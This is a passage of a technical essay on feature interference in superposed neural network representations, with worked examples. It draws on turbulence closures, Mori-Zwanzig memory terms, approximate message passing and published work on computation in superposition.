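The test is very easy to pass, though. The score $C$ is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between two vectors is at most the sum of their angles to a third, which limits $r_n$. If neighbouring layers have a similarity of 0.99, $r_n$ can't exceed 0.02, however the layers depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues also average the vectors over all tokens in a paragraph. Before averaging, the full residual stream is exactly Markov, so any memory comes from discarding information. Their test discards information about individual tokens, not the part of a vector that a dictionary misses.

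Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted the linear counterpart of the Markov term. They recorded the residual stream of seven Llama and Qwen models on 100 exam questions from each of 57 subjects, and fitted a single matrix per subject to all the steps from one layer to the next. The method is dynamic mode decomposition, a standard way to approximate the Koopman operator from data. In the middle layers, the matrix explained about 99% of the variance. It failed completely on the first step, from the raw token embeddings, and explained 73% of the variance on the last.

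Most of that success comes from the skip connection. On five subjects, the matrix's average error was 19.0% of the vector's length, compared with 24.5% for a baseline that copies the previous layer. The 99% figure also allows an error of 10% of the vector's length, so a feature that contributes 5% of the length could be entirely wrong without changing the figure much.

Kayal and Dashti also tried a nonlinear version, which did far worse than the linear one, with an error of at least 64%, and they conclude that a linear operator suffices. But their nonlinear version did worse than copying its input, so it is a poor test of whether nonlinear terms matter. They also predicted every step from the true previous state, so errors could not build up, and they did not test whether adding earlier layers explains the remaining error. *Mori-Zwanzig mode decomposition* (2023) provides tools for that test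 by extending dynamic mode decomposition with memory terms. It stresses that the resulting operators depend on the chosen projection and observables. A result for raw activations would therefore not carry over to features.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 text samples, before the attention block and before the feed-forward block of each layer. The correlation between a typical coordinate's value and its value half a layer later was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and higher in later ones. The stream therefore seems to change slowly, which fits the picture of it carrying its contents forward. The activations also grew with depth, so their distribution is not invariant.

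But Fernando and Guitchounts also found signs of the opposite behaviour. They moved the activations for one prompt to other points in the two-dimensional plane that captures the most variation, and tracked where the later layers moved them. In the lower layers the paths tended to correct themselves, as if drawn to an attractor. If the model also corrects displacements in directions that a dictionary misses, unresolved components would fade in those layers, and the memory would be shorter than the skip connection alone implies. The experiment can't settle whether it does, because it tested only a two-dimensional plane in a 4,096-dimensional space.

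None of these studies used learned features as the resolved variables. Testing the comparison would require predicting the next layer's features from the current ones with the best possible nonlinear model and measuring the remaining error. It would also require checking whether features from earlier layers reduce any of the error that a second dictionary doesn't account for. Without these measurements, there is no estimate of how many layers such a memory would last.

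## When does interference act like an unresolved stress?

Turbulence needs a closure because the average of a product contains more than the product of the averages. Interference can do the same to a feature's readout. With $\eta_i$ for the interference, the readout of feature $i$ is

$$w_i\cdot h = f_i + \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i = \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j,$$

and anyone who averages over the other features after a nonlinear step is left with an extra term.

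The comparison with the Reynolds stress, the worked numbers for a 256-dimensional network and the three-way division below are original derivations from standard formulas, not published results. Published work supports several of the steps.

### Averaging over the other features

Keep the weights fixed and collect many inputs on which feature $i$ has the same value $a$. The other features differ from input to input, so the interference $\eta$ differs too. Suppose it averages to zero with variance $v$. A linear step would then give $a$ on average. A step that squares its input gives

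$$\mathbb{E}\,(a+\eta)^2 = a^2 + v.$$

Here $a$ corresponds to the mean velocity, $\eta$ to the fluctuation, and $v$ to the Reynolds stress. Knowing $a$ is not enough to find $v$, which depends on how many other features are active and how strongly. On any single input $\eta$ has a definite value, so the closure problem comes entirely from the averaging, as it did for the single variable $\varphi$.

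ReLU is more awkward than squaring because its average depends on the whole distribution of $\eta$. If $\eta$ is the sum of many small contributions, a Gaussian with standard deviation $s=\sqrt v$ is a reasonable model. The ReLU passes $a+\eta$ whenever $\eta > -a$, and integrating over those cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+\eta) = a\,\Phi(a/s) + s\,\varphi(a/s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$, and $\varphi$ is now its density. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derive the same formula, along with exact covariances for layers with skip connections.

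In a layer of width 256 with unit feature directions chosen at random, the inner product of two directions has mean zero and variance 1/256. If 16 other features are active with value 1, their contributions have total variance 16/256, so $s = 0.25$. An inactive feature ($a=0$) then has an average readout of $0.25\,\varphi(0) = 0.100$ instead of zero. Over 4,096 inactive features this adds up to about 408, while the 16 active features contribute only 16.

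Interference raises the average reading of a feature of value 1 by only about two millionths. ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so interference changes the average only if it can push the readout across zero. With a squared activation, interference would add the same 0.0625 to every feature's average reading.

In *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, Zhou (2026) derives the average shift for an inactive feature, $\sqrt{v}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and calls the effect a ratchet because ReLU keeps positive interference and discards negative interference. Zhou uses it to argue that steering a model with many features at once must eventually fail, but the step from the average shift to failure is heuristic.

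The random directions stand in for a real dictionary, in which the directions are fixed and only the inputs vary. This makes little difference here. If the active features are drawn at random from 4,096 features with random directions, the mean interference on a typical feature is about 0.016 in magnitude instead of zero, which is small compared with 0.25.

The Gaussian assumption can cause larger errors. In the 120-degree arrangement with one active feature of value 1, the interference on each inactive feature is always $-0.5$, and the ReLU removes all of it. A zero-mean Gaussian of the same size would give an average reading of 0.2. Kuang and Lin give an example from a deeper network where a hidden value is either 0 or 2 with equal probability. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would exceed 3 about 2.3% of the time, even though the hidden value never exceeds 2.

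Carrying such averages through several layers leads to the same endless chain as in turbulence, because the new means depend on the old variances, and the new variances depend on higher-order averages. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) cuts the chain at a chosen order by tracking the mean, the covariance and, if needed, higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. On random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, this estimated the average output better than sampling with the same compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. A moment closure can therefore work very well in a wide network with random weights, where activations are nearly Gaussian, but training doesn't guarantee that they stay that way.

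### How much overlap is unavoidable?

A network could try to lower $v$ by arranging its features better than at random. The lower bound on total squared overlap from the first section limits how far this can go, and Shi and colleagues prove it as follows. Put the inner products of all $d$ unit directions into a $d\times d$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in $m$ dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $d^2/m$, and it equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal gives

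$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the minimum is 61,440. Random directions give about 65,520, which is 7% more. Even the best arrangement would reduce the average $s$ from 0.25 to 0.242 and the reading for an inactive feature from 0.100 to 0.097.

The harm that overlap causes depends on how the features are arranged, as well as on the total overlap that the bound limits. Suppose 512 features are stored in 256 dimensions as 256 opposite pairs, each pair with a dimension to itself. The squared overlaps add up to 512, exactly the minimum. If the feature values are never negative, the reading for an inactive feature is either zero or negative, and the ReLU turns both into zero. If the 512 directions were random instead, the total would be about twice as large, and the reading for an inactive feature would again be 0.100 with 16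 active features. Halving the overlap would by itself lower that reading only to about 0.07. The opposite pairs fail only when both members of a pair are active, because their readings then partly or wholly cancel.

The bound also constrains only the directions in which the features are stored, and a decoder can use different ones. Suppose none of the 4,096 features are sparse and they vary independently with variance 1. Reading each feature along its own direction then gives a total squared error of at least 61,440, while the best linear decoder has an error of 3,840. When the feature directions are arranged as well as possible, this decoder just divides every reading by 16, and it barely beats an output of all zeros, which has an error of 4,096. Linear shrinkage is therefore a poor remedy on its own, and a network that stores this many features has to rely on sparsity and a nonlinearity.

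Finally, the bound does not concern missing variables. It holds whether a researcher knows every feature exactly or knows none of them.

### The bias as a learned closure

The standard remedy is a negative bias, a constant that the network subtracts before the ReLU. In the example it has these effects:

| Bias | Inactive feature | Total over 4,096 inactive | Active feature of value 1 | Total squared error |
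|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 408 | 1.000 | 129 |
| −0.4 | 0.0058 | 24 | 0.601 | 8.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.0021 | 8.7 | 0.502 | 6.4 |
| −0.6 | 0.0007 | 2.8 | 0.406 | 7.0 |

The last column covers the 4,096 inactive features and 16 active ones, with $s = 0.25$ for all. Outputting all zeros would give a squared error of 16, and the readout without a bias has eight times that error. A network trained on squared error would learn a bias near −0.5, even though this halves the output for every active feature of value 1.

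The bias is a closure in the sense that it replaces the effect of 4,095 other features with one constant fitted to their average behaviour, much as Smagorinsky's formula uses a fitted coefficient to represent the small eddies. The bias also distorts the active features.

The network can restore the lost strength by making its weights larger, as Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models. In the example, doubling the output brings the active feature back to 1.00 but also doubles the leakage to 17. The correction is right for only one strength. With the same doubling, a feature of value 0.5 would come out as 0.20, and a feature of value 2 would come out as 3.

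Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features and found a similar loss of accuracy without any bias. The network shrank its active outputs, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, which keeps the leakage into the many inactive outputs small. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, the network handled all 100 features about equally well, but under ordinary squared error it learned half of them perfectly and ignored the rest. The loss function therefore determines how the network trades shrinkage against leakage, and whether it uses superposition at all.

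Language models show some sign of the same mechanism. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Neurons in the early layers tended to combine large input weights with large negative biases, as the toy models predict for heavy superposition. This evidence is indirect, since a neuron could have a high threshold for other reasons. They also found neurons in these layers that respond to many unrelated phrases, and adding up the activations of three of them singles out "social security" almost perfectly.

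Like any fitted closure, a bias suits the conditions it was fitted to. Here is the same bias of −0.5 with fewer and with more active features:

| Other active features | $s$ | Total leakage, no bias | Total leakage, bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 204 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 408 | 8.7 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 817 | 171 |

With 4 active features, the bias is needlessly strict, and with 64 it is far too weak. To adapt, the network needs an estimate of $v$, which it can get from the activation vector $h$. For random directions, $v$ is about $|h|^2/m$, the squared length of $h$ divided by the width. Similarly, the k-epsilon model computes its eddy viscosity partly from the total energy of the fluctuations.

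Transformers normalise the activation vector before passing it to each block. If they rescale it to length $\sqrt m$, the interference has a standard deviation of about 1 however many features are active, so a constant bias keeps the leakage constant. However, the signal shrinks as more features become active. A feature of value 1 has a readout of 8 when 4 features are active, 4 when 16 are, and 2 when 64 are. With a bias of −2, which corresponds to −0.5 in the original example, a feature of value 1 would be right at the threshold when 64 features are active.

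### Interference that carries signal

So far we have assumed that interference is unrelated to the feature it disturbs. But real features are correlated, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference between correlated features can help.

The simplest example has two features that always have the same value $f$, stored in one dimension with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt2$. The readout of feature 1 is $\tfrac12 f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2 = f$, which is correct, and half of it is interference. In general, if the feature values vary in at most $m$ independent ways, a linear network can arrange its directions so that

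$$\eta_i = (1-|w_i|^2)\,f_i.$$

The interference is then a fixed multiple of the feature itself, so Mori's projection places all of it in the resolved part and leaves no stress to model.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on real text by training small networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. With only 200 dimensions, or with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), words with related meanings formed clusters. In one such model with 1,000 dimensions, "December" contributed to the readout of "Christmas". Some interference was still harmful, and the networks used the ReLU to remove it.

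A sum of squared overlaps can therefore be a very poor estimate of the stress in a trained model. The estimate should use only the residual from regressing $\eta_i$ on $f_i$.

### When every feature and weight is kept

None of this determines whether the interference is unresolved. That depends on whether the other features have been averaged over or recorded, since a record of them can give the stress exactly.

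A complete dictionary, with $h = Wf$ exactly, needs no memory term. If a researcher also keeps every virtual weight, the input to feature $k$ at the next layer is $\sum_j U_{kj}f_j$, where $U_{kj}$ is the virtual weight from feature $j$. Many of these weights may exist only because directions overlap, but the equation includes them all, so interference is ordinary coupling between known variables. Similarly, the planets pull on one another, but their positions and velocities together still form a closed system.

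The literature on Mori-Zwanzig methods is consistent with this. *Mori-Zwanzig mode decomposition* notes that the memory and noise terms vanish when the observables describe the full system. *Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning* (2020) traces the two terms to an unfaithful choice of variables or to a continuous spectrum, which is typical of chaotic systems. Because the layers are nonlinear, Mori's linear projection would still produce a memory term here, but as with $\varphi$, that term would not indicate a missing variable.

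This closure is trivial and doesn't depend on the features, because the 256 coordinates of the activation vector already form a closed description, even if nobody can interpret them. The argument also assumes that features are directions. Shi and colleagues list cases in which a language model represents a quantity along a curve or in several dimensions, and a dictionary of single directions might then never be complete.

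A more serious objection is that activations do not determine feature values. Knowing $f$ gives $h$, but with 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, there are 3,840 independent ways to change $f$ without changing $h$. Nothing the network later computes from $h$ can depend on these changes, so they are not hidden variables in the way that water molecules are. A fluid model leaves out molecules that are physically present, whereas the feature description adds values that the network does not contain.

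They do, however, make "the features at the next layer" ambiguous. The present features determine the next activation vector, but recovering a list of features from that vector requires another rule. Sparsity can provide that rule. If two different lists with at most 16 nonzero values gave the same $h$, their difference would be a combination of at most 32 directions that adds up to zero. This almost never happens with random directions in 256 dimensions, so the sparse list is unique. Without sparsity, the researcher has to define the next features as the output of a particular encoder.

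The choice of encoder matters even when the directions are all correct. If the directions span the space, the raw inner products, interference included, determine $h$ completely, but they may not do so after passing through a ReLU. In the 120-degree arrangement, the feature values (1, 0.4, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0) both give ReLU readings of (0.8, 0, 0), although their activation vectors differ. Recording only these readings therefore leaves part of $h$ as an unresolved variable.

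Some of the lost information is still in the activations. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies features that a network suppresses by pushing their readouts below the ReLU threshold. Restoring the bias partly restored the ability to detect these features. But a bias shifts all of a feature's scores equally, so it cannot change their order. If interference makes a feature score higher on an input where it is absent than on one where it is present, no threshold on that score will separate the two inputs.

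### When interference weights are dropped

Researchers rarely want to keep every virtual weight. Two layers with 4,096 features each have 16.8 million weights between them, and most may be meaningless. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) want to separate the weights that help the network from those that exist only because of superposition. In an informal study, they trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts. The useful weights were strongly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

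Suppose someone manages to split the weights into a real part and an interference part, $U = U_{\text{real}} + U_{\text{int}}$, and drops the second. With $F$ for whatever the layer does to its inputs, the error at the next layer is

$$F(Uf) - F(U_{\text{real}}f).$$

The error from dropping weights depends only on the present features $f$, so it is neither a memory term, which would depend on earlier layers, nor noise from an unknown initial state. Errors accumulate if the simplified model runs over many layers without correction, but restoring the dropped weights would remove these errors.

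Replacing the dropped sum with a bias or a random number is therefore a convenient way to simplify a system that is already closed. Large-eddy simulation with a Gaussian filter is similar, because the smoothed velocity still determines the stress in principle.

The simplification can still fail badly on particular inputs. Suppose someone picks the 16 features out of 4,096 that overlap most with a given inactive feature. If feature directions are random, these overlaps average about 0.19, so activating all 16 features at value 1 would make the inactive feature read about 3, three times the value of a truly active feature at 1. On random inputs, a reading this high is twelve standard deviations from the mean. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. A closure fitted to averages would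 not predict them.

It is also hard to separate real weights from interference weights. Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight that do not always agree. In their more realistic toy model, the real and interference weights overlap in size, so one can't remove the interference just by deleting the small weights. In an extreme case they describe, a network has to double each of two features and stores them in opposite directions. A single weight then doubles both features, and part of it can't be assigned to either feature alone.

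### When features are missing

Now suppose the dictionary lacks some features altogether. The activation vector is

$$h = W_R f_R + W_M f_M,$$

where $R$ marks the recorded features and $M$ the missing ones. The next layer depends on both, and $f_R$ does not determine $f_M$. This is the situation for which Mori and Zwanzig built their formalism, and the missing features enter through its memory and noise terms. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2026) treats the same situation for linear systems.

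Only the interference from features missing from the dictionary is unresolved. If the dictionary misses 4 of the 16 active features in the example, the variance of 0.0625 splits into 0.047 from recorded features and 0.016 from missing ones. A researcher can calculate the first part exactly on every input. The second part has a standard deviation of 0.125 and needs a closure. A missing feature can also affect the next layer through a useful weight, which is not interference. The interference and the unresolved part of the dynamics therefore overlap only partly.

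We can estimate the strength of the memory by following a signal from a recorded feature through a missing one and back, which takes it across two virtual weights and one nonlinearity. Suppose both weights are due to interference alone and have the typical size of $1/16$. The nonlinearity multiplies a small change by the slope of the averaged ReLU, which is $\Phi(a/s)$ by the formula above. With a bias of −0.5 and $s = 0.25$, the slope is 0.977 for an active missing feature of value 1 and 0.023 for an inactive one. A small change in the recorded feature therefore returns multiplied by about 0.0038 through an active missing feature and 0.00009 through an inactive one.

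The bias that suppresses the average leakage thus also suppresses memory through inactive features, but there may be thousands of these features. If each echo returns along the same overlap by which it left, its two weights have the same sign, so all the echoes are positive. A thousand inactive missing features would then contribute about 0.09, far more than a handful of active ones. If the signs were unrelated, the echoes would mostly cancel and leave about 0.003. The size of the memory therefore depends on how the network's reading and writing directions line up, which we can't determine just by assuming random directions.

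These figures cover a single pass through one layer. In a residual stream, the skip connection also carries the missing part forward, so its effects can last for many layers.

A researcher can also restore closure by recording the reconstruction residual as an extra variable. This makes the description complete again but adds up to 256 numbers per token that nobody knows how to interpret.

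## In which models can the effect of interference be computed exactly?

In the example with 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, one readout with a bias of −0.5 left a total squared error of 6.4. Repeating the readout can bring the error almost to zero. If the feature directions are random and the procedure includes a correction based on the previous pass, one can calculate how much interference remains at every pass.

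This result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. MRI scanners use it to build an image from an incomplete scan. In the notation used here, the measurements are the activation vector $h = Wf$, the unknown list is $f$, and the directions in $W$ are known.

### Why repeated readouts go wrong

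Iterative thresholding starts from the estimate $\hat f^0 = 0$ and repeats two steps:

$$r^t = h - W\hat f^t, \qquad \hat f^{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat f^t + W^\top r^t - \theta_t\big).$$

The residual $r^t$ is the part of the activation vector that the current estimate doesn't explain. The second step reads every feature from the residual, adds the result to the estimate and subtracts a threshold $\theta_t$. The first pass is the same as a readout with a bias of $-\theta_0$.

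Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, explain why this looks promising. On the first pass, every active feature interferes with all the others. On the second, only the errors in the first estimate interfere, and these are smaller than the features. The interference should therefore shrink, allowing a lower threshold that reduces it further.

The argument fails because $W$ is the same in both passes and the errors of the first pass depend on it. An inactive feature gets past the threshold because its direction happens to overlap with the active ones, and these overlaps are the same in the second pass. The argument would be correct if the feature directions were redrawn at random before each pass.

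Coordinate $a$ of the residual enters the readout of feature $j$ with weight $W_{aj}$. If feature $j$ is above the threshold, its estimate changes by $W_{aj}r_a$, and subtracting $W\hat f$ then returns $-W_{aj}^2r_a$ to coordinate $a$. Each of these contributions is only about $1/m$ of $r_a$, but they all have the same sign, so if $n$ features are above the threshold, coordinate $a$ gets back $-(n/m)\,r_a$ in total. This is the same kind of echo that gave the variable $x$ a memory when $y$ was eliminated.

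In the example, the first pass with a threshold of 0.5 leaves about 108 features above zero, of which 93 are false alarms. The echo is therefore about $108/256$, or 42%, of the previous residual.

### The Onsager term

The remedy is to add the echo back:

$$r^t = h - W\hat f^t + \frac{n_t}{m}\,r^{t-1},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of nonzero entries in $\hat f^t$. With this change the procedure becomes approximate message passing. Physicists call the extra term an Onsager term, after Lars Onsager, because a similar correction appears in the theory of disordered magnets. There it removes the influence that a magnetic atom exerts on itself through its neighbours.

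Donoho and colleagues derived the Onsager term from a slower algorithm, in which each coordinate of $h$ exchanges a separate message with each feature, and every message leaves out what its recipient contributed. This prevents the echo, but the algorithm would need about a million messages per pass in each direction for the example. The Onsager term has the same effect for large random matrices and requires storing only one extra vector, the previous residual.

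How much difference does it make? Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, derive how the readouts of different passes are correlated when $W$ is large and random. That is enough to work out the second pass of the example with and without the correction:

| Second pass | Average reading, active feature of value 1 | Standard deviation | Total squared error with threshold 0.32 |
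|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.58 | 0.10 | 8.9 |
| With the Onsager term | 1.00 | 0.16 | 2.6 |

Without the correction, the second pass raises the error above the 6.4 left by the first. The best threshold lowers the plain version's error only to about 6.3. Its readings are less noisy than the corrected ones, but they are 42% too low for every active feature. More passes and careful tuning help plain thresholding, but in the experiments that Donoho and colleagues cite, even optimally tuned versions needed sparser signals to succeed.

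### One number for the whole iteration

With the Onsager term in place, the reading of feature $i$ at each pass behaves like $f_i + s_tZ$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $s_t$ is the same for all features. The thresholding errors then determine the interference at the next pass:

$$s_{t+1}^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i + s_tZ - \theta_t) - f_i\big)^2\Big], \qquad s_0^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{|f|^2}{m}.$$

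Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of any noise in the measurements, which is zero in the example. This recursion is called state evolution. Its starting value is the interference variance from the previous section, 0.0625. Each later value is the expected total squared error divided by the number of dimensions. With the threshold always set to twice $s_t$, the recursion gives:

| Pass | Interference $s_t$ before the threshold | Total squared error after it |
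|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

From the second pass on, the error falls by about 60% each time. The recursion also predicts that the method fails if too many features are active, because $s_t$ then levels off above zero. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the limit is about 52 active features, whatever their strengths, so the method would recover 16 but not 64. Donoho and colleagues found that this limit matches, to within numerical precision, the known limit for a much slower method, which finds the non-negative list with the smallest sum among those that reproduce $h$ exactly.

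Donoho and colleagues supported state evolution with simulations, and Bayati and Montanari proved it. Their proof works from what the estimates so far have revealed about $W$, rather than from how the estimates depend on $W$. This is simple for a Gaussian matrix because each pass reveals how $W$ acts in a few directions and leaves its action in all the others as random as before. The calculation produces several non-Gaussian terms. All but one vanish as the matrix grows, and the Onsager term cancels the one that remains.

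So there is a closed description of interference that tracks a single variable. In the Mori-Zwanzig equation, a physicist includes a memory term because the real system has a memory, but here the designer adds one to the algorithm to cancel a memory that would otherwise appear in the equation for the error. Plain thresholding runs without any record of the past, but its error can't be predicted from $s_t$ alone. Storing the previous residual, as approximate message passing does, makes the error depend only on the present $s_t$.

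Nobody adds the term by hand to a network trained by gradient descent. The network may not always need it, because a network with independent random weights in each layer resembles the imaginary version in which $W$ is redrawn before each pass. A transformer whose features keep the same directions along the residual stream is closer to the version with a fixed $W$, where the errors return.

### When the directions are not random

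Bayati and Montanari's theorem requires independent Gaussian entries in $W$ and holds in the limit where $d$ and $m$ grow in proportion, for any fixed number of passes. With only 256 dimensions, results from an actual run would scatter around the values in the table. Donoho and colleagues got comparable results with non-Gaussian random matrices, including random selections of rows from a Fourier transform, but Bayati and Montanari left open how far this extends.

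A small systematic overlap is much more damaging. Suppose all the feature directions share a slight common component, so that their overlaps average 0.02 instead of zero. That is a third of the typical overlap of about 0.06 between two random directions. In the example, the 16 active features then raise every reading by $16 \times 0.02 = 0.32$. About 980 features pass the first threshold instead of 108, and their estimates add up to about 154 instead of the true sum of 16. The second pass overcorrects and lowers all the readings by about 1.5, so nearly every feature falls below the threshold. With an estimate of zero, there is nothing to subtract from $h$ and the Onsager term is also zero, so the third pass repeats the first and the procedure never settles.

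Learned features are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. Prieto and colleagues found that networks place related words in clusters. The feature overlaps are therefore neither independent nor zero on average. One can subtract a known common component, but clusters would need a correction that reflects their structure.

### Layers that clean up after themselves

A network can also remove the interference before it builds up. This is easiest when features are Boolean (0 or 1), because a nonlinearity can then round a reading of 0.9 or 1.1 back to 1.

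*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs deep networks that compute with more features than they have neurons. Their basic operation is AND, which outputs 1 when two given features are both active. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, rather than to a single pair as in the simple approach, and its bias makes it respond only when at least two features in that subset are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features 1 and 2 shows whether both are active. Other active features disturb a few of those neurons, but the average is nearly right when features are sparse.

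If one stacks such layers, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. It works in three steps:

1. Assign each feature a random set of about $\sqrt{m/k}$ neurons with random signs, where $k$ is the number of active features.
2. Read each feature approximately and write its value, with those signs, to the neurons in its set.
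3. Round every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from ReLUs.

If the total error at a neuron is below one third, rounding removes it completely. The next layer is still affected by the overlap between the new random sets, but not by the old errors.

With $k = 16$ and $m = 256$, each feature would get 4 neurons and each neuron would serve 64 features. Sixty-four independent reading errors with random signs add up to about 8 times a single error, so the interference on each reading would have to be well below 0.04. The interference in the example is 0.25, so the layer would fail.

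The theorem has the same problem at this scale. It guarantees a network with width about $d^{2/3}k^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, and two layers for each layer of the logical circuit. The network works for all but a negligible fraction of inputs on which at most $k$ features are active at every stage. Ignoring logarithms and constants, for 4,096 features with 16 active, the construction has a width of $4{,}096^{2/3} \times 16^2 = 65{,}536$, which is more neurons than features. It saves neurons only if $d$ exceeds $k^6$, which is about 17 million features when 16 are active.

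Adler and Shavit's construction in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) needs fewer neurons but stronger sparsity. It computes $d$ ANDs with about $\sqrt d\log d$ neurons and no errors. When each feature takes part in only a few ANDs, the construction gives each AND its own random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs there. Subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU leaves a signal only if both inputs are present. The next matrix averages over each set, which dilutes stray activity from overlapping sets. A final threshold removes the stray activity that remains, so any number of these operations can be chained.

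The basic version allows only two active inputs. For $k$ active inputs, the width grows by a factor of $k2^k\log d$, and $k2^k$ alone is about a million for $k = 16$. Adler and Shavit also prove that any network of this kind needs at least about $\sqrt{d\log d}$ neurons. There are so many ways to choose $d$ ANDs that specifying one choice takes about $d\log d$ bits, and a network of width $m$ with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight can store only about $m^2$ bits. The argument holds for any activation function. It also implies that a network can compute with far fewer features than it can represent, since the number it can represent can grow exponentially with the width.

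In both constructions, the Boolean features at one layer determine those at the next, and the leftover interference disappears before it matters. The features therefore have a closed description without memory or noise. But these networks have no skip connections, which would carry old errors past the rounding. Hänni and colleagues mention weak evidence that GPT-2 damps small disturbances. Their proofs also don't cover features with continuous values, where a reading of 0.9 may be correct.

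### Reliability on typical and on chosen inputs

Even with random directions, the number of dimensions needed depends on what counts as success. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate this for a single layer that computes the AND of every pair among $d$ features, $k$ of which are active at random. The layer adds the readings of the two features and compares the sum with a threshold. The obvious threshold is 1.5, halfway between one active feature and two. When $d$ is vastly larger than $k$, the required dimensions are:

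| Requirement | Threshold 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero | $16\,k\log d$ | $4\,k\log d$ |
| All outputs correct with probability near 1 | $8\,k\log d$ | $2\,k\log d$ |

It may seem odd that getting every output right is the cheaper requirement. The reason is that the outputs share their readings. If one inactive feature has an unusually high reading, it can spoil its AND with many of the active features at once. Errors then come in rare, enormous bursts, which raise the average without affecting most inputs. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, with 1,024 active features out of $1{,}024^{64}$, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors was about $3\times10^{19}$. (They never construct the features, since only the most extreme readings matter.)

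A closure that matches only the variance of the interference would not show that many features fail together. The Gaussian formula for the averaged ReLU readout has this limitation because it treats each feature separately, though it gives the correct average error for each one.

For small systems, Li and colleagues replace the logarithms with Gaussian quantiles. With 16 of 4,096 features active, their formula gives about 1,050 dimensions for computing all the ANDs with the best threshold, and about 400 for only reading every feature correctly. State evolution gives a limit of about 104 dimensions for approximate message passing, so repeated passes need roughly a quarter as many dimensions as a single threshold layer to read the features.

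All these figures assume that the active features are chosen without regard to their directions. If an adversary who knows the directions picks the active features, the requirement rises from order $k\log d$ to order $k^2\log d$. Random interference grows like $\sqrt k$ because contributions of different signs partly cancel. An adversary can choose features whose overlaps with one target all have the same sign, so the interference grows in proportion to $k$. The 16 well-chosen features in the previous section worked this way. Li and colleagues prove the result for the threshold of 1.5 and give only the order of growth.

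### When past inputs interfere

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and keeps a running state. If the update is linear, the state is

$$h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Wf_t = Wf_t + AWf_{t-1} + A^2Wf_{t-2} + \dots$$

An input feature that arrived $a$ steps ago lies along the direction $A^aw_i$. The state therefore has to hold separate directions for the same feature at different ages, and these can overlap just as the directions of two different features can. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, call this temporal superposition. They study it by training networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay.

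Here the memory kernel is known exactly. A readout direction $v$ gives inputs of age $a$ the weights $v\cdot A^aw_i$. These weights appear as memory to someone who records only the inputs and the output, but not to someone who records the whole state.

The 120-degree arrangement shows how a network can keep the ages apart. Suppose the state has two dimensions, there is one feature, and the network must repeat it after two steps. Let each step rotate the state by 120 degrees and halve its length. Write the new input at 120 degrees from the readout direction, so that it moves to 240 degrees and then lines up with the readout exactly when it is due. If we scale the output so that the due input has weight 1, the weights are:

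| Age of the input | 0 | 1 | 2 (due) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the readout | −2 | −1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.125 |

When inputs are rare, a ReLU on the output removes all the negative contributions, and the only false signal in the table is a weak repeat at age 5. Without the shrinking, that repeat would be as strong as the original. But shrinking also makes recent inputs relatively stronger. If a second input arrives just as the first is due to be recalled, the second input's weight of −2 cancels the recall.

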